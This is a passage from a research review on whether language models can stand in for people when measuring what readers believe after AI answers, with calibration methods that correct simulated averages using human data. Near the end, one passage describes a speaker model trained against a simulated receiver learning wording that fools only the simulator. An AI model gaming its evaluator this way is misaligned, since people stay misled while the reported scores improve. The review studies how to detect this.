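| Receivers | Both figures | Footnote | Figure left out | Average error in level | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 60% | 70% | – | 20 points |
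| Simulator A | 80% | 90% | 100% | 30 points | 20 points |
| Simulator B | 35% | 60% | 85% | 10 points | 50 points |
| Simulator C | 62% | 60% | 58% | 8 points | −4 points |

Simulator A gets the levels wrong but the order and the effect right, so a developer could use it to choose between versions but not to report how many people each one misleads. Simulator B gets the order right but overestimates the effect. Simulator C comes closest to the human levels, but a developer who used it to choose a version would publish the most misleading one.

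A simulator should also reproduce how much people's beliefs vary. If every simulated reader gives the average human belief, the simulation will understate the average squared error. Too little variation inflates effect sizes, which researchers usually state in standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points among people and 10 points among simulated readers, a 10-point rise in belief is 0.4 standard deviations for people and 1 standard deviation for simulated readers.

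Large experiments also show that models can predict the level of people's responses relatively well and still estimate treatment effects poorly. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used three small commercial models to simulate 59,508 participants in 62 countries from an experiment on 11 ways of changing attitudes to climate change. The models' predictions of individual responses were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, almost as accurate as regressions fitted to human data, which were off by 23 to 24 points. But the models' estimates of the 11 methods' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

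This can happen because an effect is a difference between two conditions. If a simulator overstates belief by 3 points in one condition and understates it by 3 in the other, both levels look accurate but the effect is off by 6. Li and Ji also chose prompts by how well they reproduced the control group's responses, which is all a researcher could do before running an experiment. The chosen prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

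### Replaying Rel-A.I. with models

Wang and Hu ran the most direct test of simulated reliance on AI answers. They repeated the Rel-A.I. experiment on subject matter, in which people saw the opening words of an answer and chose either to rely on it or to look the answer up. They used open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as receivers, and the 90 questions printed in the original study.

In one version, small models wrote their decision in words. In the other, four models chose between the letters A and B, one of which meant "rely". Wang and Hu recorded the probability that the model gave to relying, then swapped the letters and averaged the two results. The second version gave these figures:

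| Receivers | Reliance, mathematics, strong wording | Reliance, law, strong wording | Average error in reliance rates | Average error in subject differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 83.3% | – | – |
| Mistral Small | 43.2% | 33.4% | 22.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Qwen 72B | 55.2% | 1.8% | 30.9 points | 19.6 points |
| Qwen 32B | 74.0% | 5.5% | 35.5 points | 20.0 points |
| Qwen 7B | 37.1% | 0.0% | 43.5 points | 9.1 points |
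| Another 50 people (expected) | – | – | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The last column compares every pair of subjects at the same strength of wording. For example, when the wording was strong, people relied on answers about college mathematics 6.8 points more than on answers about law, while Qwen 72B relied on them 53.4 points more. The human gaps averaged 4.6 points, so assuming no difference between subjects would give an average error of 4.6 points, about half that of the best model in the table. The expected figures for another 50 people assume that every choice was independent.

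A simulator can also have a low error on differences because it responds the same way to every subject. The smallest model, Qwen 0.5B, chose to look up every answer, so it showed no differences between subjects. Its error on differences was 4.6, lower than that of any other simulator in either version, even though its reliance rates were off by 50 points.

The larger Qwen models matched the order of the 15 human rates much better, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, mainly because they relied more on strongly worded answers than on weakly worded ones. But wording affected the models less than it affected people. People relied on strongly worded answers 77 points more often than on weakly worded ones, while the gap for Mistral Small was 32 points. Testing a confident tone on Mistral Small would therefore underestimate its effect on people by more than half.

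Evidence that models can rank subjects is weaker. Qwen 7B matched the direction of seven of the eight clear differences between subjects in the human results, but all eight involve mathematics, so a general tendency to favor mathematics would be enough to do well. When Wang and Hu tried all 120 ways of reassigning the subject names, 12 matched at least seven of the differences.

People may have relied more on the mathematics agent because of its label or because of its questions. To separate these explanations, Wang and Hu tested three models on every pairing of question and agent, including law questions with the mathematics agent. Averaged over all 90 questions, Qwen 72B relied on the strongly worded mathematics agent 21.1 points more than on the law agent. Mistral Small showed almost no difference (−0.4 points).

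Mistral Small did respond to the labels, however. It relied on a strongly worded agent 13.3 points more when the agent's subject matched the question. Each label helped on questions in its own subject, so the gains largely cancelled out when Wang and Hu compared labels across all the questions. Nobody has run the swapped version with people for comparison.

Wang and Hu wrote eight personas that varied in familiarity with trivia, the habit of checking answers and use of chatbots. With these personas, the average error in reliance rates for Phi 3.5 mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points. But its error on subject differences rose from 10.3 to 17.2, which a check of reliance rates alone would have missed.

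This comparison rests on 15 percentages from one study of 50 people. Rel-A.I. did not release individual choices or the phrase that went with each question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings. Wang and Hu also did not test a frontier model. Their results are a good reason not to use the models they tested in place of people for this task, but a stronger model might do better.

### Simulated users in conversation

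Developers of AI agents have used simulated users for longer, and several teams have now replaced them with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests such as returning an order, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. The researchers picked 18 tasks based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded with simulated users. They took three tasks at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%, so its average was 50%.

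Across the six levels, the agent's success rates with people and simulated users differed by 15.1 percentage points on average, although its overall average of 45.2% with participants in the United States looks close to its average with simulated users. With these participants, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated attempts.

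Task selection probably explains some of that gap. Each difficulty level was based on five attempts, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five about a third of the time. The agent might have succeeded on some of the "0%" tasks if the simulation had been repeated.

The simulation was also less accurate for some people than for others. The average gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% against 50.6%). Its success rate also depended on which model played the user. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

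Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 user simulators. The simulators were too polite and too much alike, gave all their details at the start, and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. They also gave the agent higher ratings than people did. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

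Whether a user objects to what an assistant tells her is more direct evidence about her beliefs than task success or politeness. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) used real chatbot conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a user's claim. Models wrote simulated versions of the user's next message, and another model judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back, for example by doubting the assistant or insisting on the original claim.

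| Who replied | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users objected more often when the assistant disagreed with them than when it agreed, but GPT-6 Luna objected equally often in both cases. Sonnet and Opus came closer to the human difference, but they objected far more often than real users in both cases. Huang ran these two Claude models on only 200 conversations, so their figures are less certain.

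When playing the user, Luna seemed to react mainly to whether the assistant was right. After the assistant endorsed a claim, Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time when the assistant's position was correct and 58.1% when it was wrong. Real users pushed back 7.2% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the edge. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna explained why it fails. Luna corrected the claim it was supposed to hold in this way in 10 of 20 similar conversations, and no real user did so.

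A receiver that corrects false claims while playing someone who believes them will make false answers look less misleading than they are, but the size of the difference is uncertain. When challenged, Luna often said the assistant had misread its request, and in about half of those replies it was insisting on its original point. Counting that half as pushback reduces the shortfall in Luna's sensitivity to disagreement from 12 points to about 5. Also, the assistant was not randomly assigned to agree or disagree, and models rather than people did the labelling.

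### Simulated patients

The strongest evidence about beliefs comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of a patient's symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a health website.

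The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people without a chatbot had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. People with a chatbot were no better at choosing what to do than people without one.

Information got lost in both directions between people and the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details, and the person supplied more later in only seven of those. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many people did not include it in their final answer. A study that scored only the models' text would have missed these omissions from people's final answers.

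The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, telling it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and consult one of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations. The published odds imply that people without a chatbot did so at most about 48% of the time. The real participants did worse with a chatbot than without one, but anyone who compared the simulated patients with the people who had no chatbot would have concluded that chatbots help people recognise what is wrong.

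Simulated patients also varied much less than real people did. Each combination of model and medical scenario had ten simulated conversations, and in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten or none ended with the right choice of care.

The simulation also did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. For choosing care, the slopes relating human scores to simulated ones were between 0.20 and 0.33, so when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored 6 to 10 points higher on average. These low slopes make the simulation look worse than it was, because the simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%. If human scores ran from 20% to 60% in exactly the same order, the slope could still be only 0.4. For naming conditions, the slopes were zero or slightly negative, with wide margins of error, so there was no sign that the simulation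 could rank the scenarios by how hard people found them.

These chatbots date from 2024, and the participants were not ill. Newer models may produce better questions and clearer explanations, which would improve the advice but would not make GPT-4o a more realistic simulated patient.

### Replications of social-science experiments

Simulated participants have done much better at reproducing published experiments. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, and reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) from published studies of media.

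Other results are also encouraging. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of such work, describes simulations built from long interviews with 1,000 people. The simulations predicted each person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Larger models sometimes do better. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the largest Qwen 2.5 model reproduced seven of nine experiments in operations management, while the 7-billion-parameter version reproduced three.

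These successes are strongest for the direction of an effect. Cui and colleagues found that simulated effects were two to three times as large as human ones. Too little variation among simulated answers could account for much of this, since the same shift in belief gives a standardized effect 2.5 times as large when the standard deviation is 10 points instead of 25.

More seriously, when people showed no significant effect, the models still produced one 68% to 83% of the time, nearly the rate at which they reproduced real effects. Suppose a developer tests 100 wording changes, 20 of which change what people believe. A simulation that flags 77% of the changes that have an effect and 75% of those that don't would flag about 15 of the 20 and 60 of the other 80. Only about a fifth of the flagged changes would affect what people believe, the same share as among all 100.

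That calculation may be too harsh, because some of the human experiments could have missed small effects that a less noisy simulation picked up. A developer could also rank the changes by size instead of counting significant results. Hullman and colleagues report correlations between human and simulated effect sizes of about 0.85 in one large set of experiments and 0.5 in another, so such a ranking would help the developer decide which changes to test on people first.

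Models are worse at predicting interactions, where an effect depends on another factor, such as when an answer misleads laypeople but not doctors. Cui and colleagues' models reproduced 46% to 63% of interactions, and those in the media study reproduced only 6 of 22. Interactions are also hard to replicate in human studies, so model error doesn't account for all of the mismatches. Still, a simulator that predicts the average effect correctly may be wrong about who is most likely to be misled.

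Performance also varies with the topic. Hullman and colleagues note that in Cui and colleagues' study, the replication rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42% on sensitive subjects such as race and gender. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with published findings in 30 tests, and the models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. A simulator that showed no effect would score 50 on the tests of behaviour. Some combinations of model, persona and prompt scored above 95 on particular tests, but newer and larger models were not consistently better.

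### True but incomplete statements

Few studies have directly compared the beliefs that people and models form from true but incomplete statements. This is a large gap because these statements are where scoring beliefs has the clearest advantage over checking whether each sentence is true.

The closest work tests whether models understand what a speaker implies. In an item from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), someone asks how Alex's talent show performance went, and Betsy replies only that Alex sang a song. Readers are expected to infer that the performance was dull. *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (2024) used lines from a Chinese sitcom and found that GPT-4 chose the implied meaning 94% of the time, compared with 93.1% for people. Most of the other models scored between 20% and 60%.

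A model can choose the implied meaning without believing it. It could correctly report that "8 of 10 patients recovered" suggests the drug works, but give that conclusion a probability of 0.1 because no placebo group is mentioned. Such a model would pass the sitcom test but still be a poor substitute for the trusting reader. The same distinction applies to *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which had models judge whether someone who had been lied to had really consented. Seven of eight models reproduced a surprising pattern in people's judgements, but the models were judging someone else's deception and had been told about the lie.

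Models can be misled without being told anything false. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025) collected more than 16,000 responses to ordinary and misleading charts and found that even advanced models often misinterpreted the misleading ones. To use those models as simulated receivers, a researcher would also need to know that the same charts mislead people to a similar degree.

Asking models to label misleading text does not avoid the disagreement seen among human judges. Jones and colleagues found that model judges, like human ones, agreed less on misleading statements than on statements with any other label.

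Texts for a proper comparison already exist. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) contains 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Models summarised the facts once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal, such as a university that wants more students. Given a goal, the models put favourable facts earlier and described costs more gently, for example by calling a maximum of $8,900 "just $8,900". They rarely left out more of the unfavourable facts than in the neutral summaries. Even for the model that changed most, the extra imbalance came to about one fact in every ten summaries.

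Giannouris and colleagues scored the summaries but did not measure their effect on readers. A researcher could show both versions to people and to simulated receivers, ask each whether the decision seems wise, and compare how much the slanted version changes each group's answers. Because the scenarios are invented, neither group could already know the facts. Adding versions that leave out an unfavourable fact would also test the effect of omissions.

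### Why simulated receivers differ from people

Simulated receivers probably differ from people partly because models know too much. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) reproduced three classic experiments but not a fourth, on the "wisdom of crowds", in which people's individual guesses are usually poor. Some models answered far more accurately than people do, which the paper calls a "hyper-accuracy distortion". A simulated receiver with this distortion will reject false answers that would fool people.

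Telling a model to set its knowledge aside only partly works. Huang told Luna to use only what the user had shown. The effect of a challenge's correctness on how often Luna pushed back fell from 41 points to 31, but Luna still disputed 52.0% of mistaken challenges, compared with 53.7% before. Either the instruction failed to suppress Luna's knowledge, or something besides knowledge makes it dispute mistaken challenges.

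Models also respond too uniformly. Running one model 100 times simulates much the same receiver each time, whereas 100 people differ in their habits and experience. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which simulated responses varied less than human ones. If an answer misleads only a small minority, a simulator that nearly always gives the majority's response will miss the harm.

Simulated receivers' actions are also more consistent with their beliefs than people's are. In Li and Ji's human data, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with taking action (0.11), but the correlation for GPT-4o-mini was 0.39. Simulated receivers may therefore be more likely than people to act on a false belief, which matters for studies that record decisions instead of beliefs.

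Differences in effort can also change a study's conclusions. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), people and GPT-4o revised summaries for a given audience while a system learned their preferences. GPT-4o's summaries for children were nearly twice as long as people's. Two methods of learning preferences beat the baseline in the simulation, but only one improved over time with people, and the participants who used that method mostly deleted sentences. Only 30 of the 76 recruits remained in the analysis, so the human result is tentative.

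A simulator that has memorised a famous experiment can reproduce its result even if it can't predict how people would react to something new. Hullman and colleagues cite a survey of 53 comparisons between people and models, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios. High replication rates are therefore weaker evidence that a simulator can predict how people will react to a newly written AI answer than that it can reproduce another well-known experiment.

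Small changes to a prompt can also shift results by more than the effect under study. When Wang and Hu swapped which letter meant "rely", reliance rates moved by 4 to 8 points on average and by as much as 25 points for one combination of subject and wording. The human differences between subjects averaged 4.6 points. Changing the number of prompts that the computer processed together shifted Qwen 7B's response to one identical prompt by 21.5 points. A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the most plausible result could easily report an effect that comes from the prompt.

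## Fitting and correcting simulated receivers with human data

Simulated receivers answer differently from people. Researchers can use a small amount of human data either to adjust the simulator until it answers more like people do, or to correct the averages it produces without changing the simulator.

### A simulated reader fitted to 30 students

Soós and colleagues took the first approach in their study of science writing. Thirty students answered 180 questions on 30 topics before and after reading. Their accuracy rose by 58.6 percentage points after a news article, 54.0 after an abstract and 26.7 after a social media post. The researchers then built a simulated reader from GPT-4o mini and tried to make it reproduce the students' answers.

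The simulator plays one of five personas, which the researchers wrote after looking at how the students had responded. One persona gives up unless the answer is obvious, another remembers only the gist, and another misremembers a detail and feels sure of it. After reading a news article or an abstract, the simulator writes two short versions of what its persona might remember, then answers from one of them without seeing the text again. It may say "I do not know". It states a probability for each option, and a program draws one answer from those probabilities.

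The researchers tuned the simulator to match three shares: right answers, wrong answers and "I do not know". They then compared versions of the simulator, adding one component at a time:

| Who answered | Right | Wrong | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| With personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| With a short memory as well | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
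| With "I do not know" as well | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| With stated probabilities as well | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The students' 35.2% is lower than the study's other averages imply, so this comparison may cover only some of their answers.

Personas seem to add almost nothing, but the order of the steps biased the comparison against them. The persona that gives up easily is told to choose "I do not know", but that option only became available two steps later.

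The simulator in the fifth row came much closer to the students' accuracy than the original model did, but it was wrong only 8.5% of the time. It mostly replaced the students' false beliefs with admitted ignorance, so it would have made a misleading text look nearly harmless. Using stated probabilities fixed most of this problem, although the simulator still gave wrong answers about 10 percentage points less often than the students did.

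Matching overall shares is also easier than predicting which texts people learn most from. The correlation between simulated and human gains rose from −0.06 for the original model to only 0.26 with all the components.

The quality of the fit depended on what the simulator had read:

| Stage | Error in share of right answers | Error in share of "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 15.1 points | 19.3 points |
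| After a news article | 9.9 points | 0.9 points |
| After an abstract | 5.9 points | 1.0 points |
| After a social media post | 6.8 points | 22.4 points |

Before reading, the simulator answered more questions correctly than the students did, so it would understate how much they learned even if its answers matched theirs exactly afterwards. After it was given social media posts, it answered "I do not know" too often.

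These figures probably overstate the simulator's accuracy, because the same 30 students supplied the answers used to write the personas, tune the settings and check the result. Fitting the simulator on 20 topics and predicting answers on the other ten would have been a fairer test.

### New readers and new articles

A second human study came closer to an independent test. A language model wrote several news articles about each of many abstracts, and the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the articles with a positive simulated gain. People recruited through Prolific then read new articles from the tuned model and from an untuned version that drafted and revised its own work. The study covered 20 topics and 640 readings.

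After reading the tuned model's articles, people answered 88.1% of questions correctly, compared with 85.5% after reading the other model's. Their gain as a share of the largest possible gain was 0.777, against 0.719 for the other model's readers (p = 0.048). The raw accuracy gains were similar, at 45.7 and 44.6 points (p = 0.695), partly because the tuned model's readers knew slightly more at the start. The evidence that they learned more is therefore weak, although people preferred the tuned model's articles in 87% of direct comparisons.

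The study also can't show that using the simulator to select articles caused the improvement, because the comparison model wasn't fine-tuned. Training on every article might have worked just as well. Soós and colleagues did compare training on selected articles with training on all of them, but they evaluated the results only with the simulated reader.

The simulator correctly predicted which of the two models people would learn more from, and its estimate of the difference (0.05) was close to the difference measured in people (0.06). But it underestimated how much people learned from each model by more than half, and its predictions for individual topics correlated only weakly with people's results. A developer could reasonably use it to decide which of two models to test on people first, but not to report how much people learn or to identify the articles that leave them misinformed.

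One pair of articles shows how this kind of selection might discourage omissions. The question was whether volcanic rocks intermediate between basalt and rhyolite were common at Yellowstone in a certain period, and the correct answer was no. The untuned model's article covered basalt and rhyolite but omitted the fact that the intermediate rocks were missing, while the tuned model's article included it.

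With far more data, researchers can fine-tune the model instead of changing its prompts. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a study of survey simulators, reports that Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on about 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants in social-science experiments. The tuned models' errors in predicting new experiments were 26% and 30% lower than GPT-4o's. None of the studies covered here has a dataset of that size on what people believe after reading AI answers.

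### Interchangeable receivers or imperfect evidence

Even with a better fit, researchers still need to know how far to trust the simulator on a text that no person has read. Hullman and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In what they call heuristic validation, researchers show that a model resembles people in one setting and then treat the two as interchangeable in another. In statistical calibration, researchers assume that the model is wrong and use human answers to estimate by how much.

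Treating people and models as interchangeable requires two strong conditions. The model must not have seen the test material in training, and its errors must not change the quantity being estimated. High accuracy doesn't guarantee the second condition. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by about 30%. The estimate's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

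A researcher could check the second condition only by collecting the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace. Hullman and colleagues therefore consider simulation less risky for choosing what to test on people, which is how Soós and colleagues used it. Hullman and colleagues recommend calibration for claims about how many people an answer misleads.

### Correcting a simulated average

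Calibration needs some items that both people and the simulator have judged. In its simplest form, the formula is:

corrected average = simulated average on all items + (human average − simulated average on shared items)

Suppose a simulated reader judges 5,000 wrong answers and accepts 30% of them. On a random sample of 200 of these answers, people accept 48% and the simulated reader accepts 34%. The simulated reader's rate is 14 points too low on the sample, so the corrected rate of false acceptance is 30 + (48 − 34) = 44%.

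The result is lower than the 48% that people accepted because the simulator accepted the shared answers more often than the full set (34% against 30%). The randomly drawn answers were probably slightly more persuasive than average, and the formula adjusts for this.

This method is older than its current name, prediction-powered inference. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that survey researchers know the same formula as the difference estimator. The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, because the simulator's bias enters both simulated averages and cancels out.

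Without the correction, a large simulation can produce a narrow confidence interval around a wrong estimate. The 95% interval around the uncorrected 30% runs from about 29% to 31% because it reflects only the number of simulated items. Simulating another 50,000 items would narrow the interval further without correcting the estimate.

### When the simulator adds information

An estimate that is right on average can still be too noisy to be useful. Let h be a person's verdict on an item and s the simulator's, with 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting. The variance of the corrected average is Var(s)/5,000 + Var(h − s)/200. The first term is tiny, and the second depends on how well the simulator predicts which answers people accept, not just how many.

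If the correlation between human and simulated verdicts is 0.3, they disagree on about 70 of the 200 shared items. People accept about 49 that the simulator rejects, and the simulator accepts about 21 that people reject. The 14-point gap is what remains after these disagreements partly cancel, so it varies a lot from one sample to the next. These are the resulting standard errors, in percentage points:

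| Correlation | 200 human verdicts alone | Plain correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the researcher would get a more precise estimate by ignoring all 5,000 simulated verdicts and reporting the human average. At 0.8, the plain correction is about as precise as 480 human verdicts would be. But yes-or-no verdicts with acceptance rates of 48% and 34% can't have a correlation above about 0.75, so the last row requires a simulator that states probabilities.

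The weighted correction avoids the loss by relying on the simulator only as much as it deserves. It starts from the human average and adds a fraction, w, of the difference between the two simulated averages:

weighted average = human average + w × (simulated average on all items − simulated average on shared items)

The estimate is the plain correction, 48 + (30 − 34) = 44%, when the weight w is 1, and the human average, 48%, when w is 0. The best weight is the covariance of the human and simulated verdicts divided by the variance of the simulated verdicts, reduced slightly because the number of simulated items is finite. At a correlation of 0.3, the best weight is about 0.30 and the estimate is 46.8%.

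The researcher has to estimate the weight from the same scarce human data, which adds error. Mani and colleagues show that for normally distributed data, the weighted estimate beats human data alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of shared items. This threshold is about 0.07 for 200 items, so there is little risk of doing worse, but it is 0.24 for 20 items. Using the same verdicts to choose the weight and calculate the estimate can also make the error bars too narrow. Mani and colleagues avoid this by splitting the human data in half and using each half to choose the weight for the other.

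In practice, simulators have added little. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) simulated answers to survey questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court, then corrected them with 100 human answers. The simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. The weighted correction reduced this error to between 3% and 5%, but on average it increased precision only as much as 1 to 7 extra human answers would have. The best single result was equivalent to 14 extra answers. The plain correction was worse than using no simulator, equivalent to losing 32 to 43 of the 100 human answers.

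Hullman and colleagues report a similar result for 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. Adding 100,000 simulated decisions helped no more than adding 1,275 human ones would have. Gains of 13% or 14% correspond to a correlation of about 0.35, so the first row of the table is closer to current results than the last row. Better models may raise the correlation, but people's own answers vary from one occasion to the next, which limits how well anything can predict them.

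### Dividing the human data

Researchers need separate human data for fitting a simulator and for correcting it. Suppose they tune the simulator on the 200 shared items until it accepts 44% of them, but its results on the other answers hardly change. The measured gap then falls from 14 points to 4, and the corrected estimate from 44% to about 34%, even though people are as easily misled as before.

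Krsteski and colleagues tested different ways of dividing 1,000 human answers in the diet survey between fine-tuning and the correction. Error was lowest with 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for the correction. Using more for fine-tuning made the estimates more precise but more biased.

A correction for the whole population can increase the error for a subgroup. In the same survey, such a correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

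This also limits the formula's use in training. Adding 14 points to every answer's simulated acceptance rate leaves the answers in the same order, so a speaker model trained on the corrected scores would learn much the same thing as one trained on the uncorrected scores. To improve the reward, researchers have to fit the simulator better or estimate how its error varies with features of the answer, such as length.

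### Which items and which people

The correction assumes that the shared items are a random sample of the whole set. Suppose the simulator's estimate of false acceptance is 5 points too low for short answers and 25 points too low for long ones, and the 5,000 answers are half short and half long. The true average gap is 15 points. If the researcher saves money by making 90% of the shared items short, the measured gap is 7 points. Collecting more human verdicts in the same way would narrow the uncertainty around 7 without bringing the estimate closer to 15.

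Oversampling some items is fine if the researcher records each item's chance of being chosen. If long answers were three times as likely to be chosen as short ones, each long answer should count a third as much.

Which people give the ratings matters, as well as which items they rate. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) examines cases where raters differ from the target population or some of them drop out. On three datasets with deliberately skewed samples, 95% intervals from the usual weighted correction contained the true value no more than 3% of the time on average. The paper's method combines a model that predicts human ratings with weights that make the sample resemble the target population. Its intervals contained the true value between 86% and 100% of the time. In theory, the method works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough.

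One of the three datasets was entirely artificial, and GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings in another, so the results are better evidence about the statistical method than about people. The method also fails, as ordinary reweighting does, if panel members differ from users in unrecorded ways.

### Checking again after training

A correction also depends on the speaker model whose answers people judged. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, call it transport failure when a correction works for one model's answers but not another's. This can happen even if both models answer the same questions, because the new model's writing style may cause different errors in the simulator or judge.

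Training against a simulated receiver makes this more likely, because the speaker may learn wording that works only on that receiver. Suppose training reduces simulated false acceptance from 30% to 10%. A researcher who still adds the old 14-point correction would report that human false acceptance fell from 44% to 24%. But if the speaker has learned hedges that affect only the simulator, people may still accept 45% of its wrong answers. The gap would then be 35 points, and the researcher could not detect the change from the old human data.

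Landesberg and Narayan propose collecting between 50 and 200 fresh judgements for each new model to check whether the corrected scores are still right on average. They fitted a correction to the answers of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and applied it to four variants. The corrected scores were right on average for a repeat run of the same model, a version with a different prompt and a larger Llama model. For a version told to give confusing, low-quality answers, they were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

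That experiment used GPT-5's scores in place of human judgements, and none of the variants had been trained against the judge. It shows that a correction can fail, but not how often training would make one fail. In a separate test on programming tasks, a correction also failed when GPT-4o mini judged its own work. LACIE's main experiment used Mistral-7B as both speaker and listener, so correcting that listener would need particular care.

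A passed check is weaker evidence than a failed one. In the false-acceptance example, with a correlation of 0.3, comparing 200 old and 200 new human verdicts would miss a 10-point change in the gap about half the time. Re-estimating the correction from only the new verdicts is safer.

Soós and colleagues used their simulator once to select training articles, then tested the tuned model's new articles on people. They warn that training directly on the simulator's score could increase overfitting to the simulator's quirks. A developer who trained that way would need human judgements at several points during training. Ten rounds of 200 judgements would total 2,000, whereas Band and colleagues used nearly 770,000 simulated readings to train their model.
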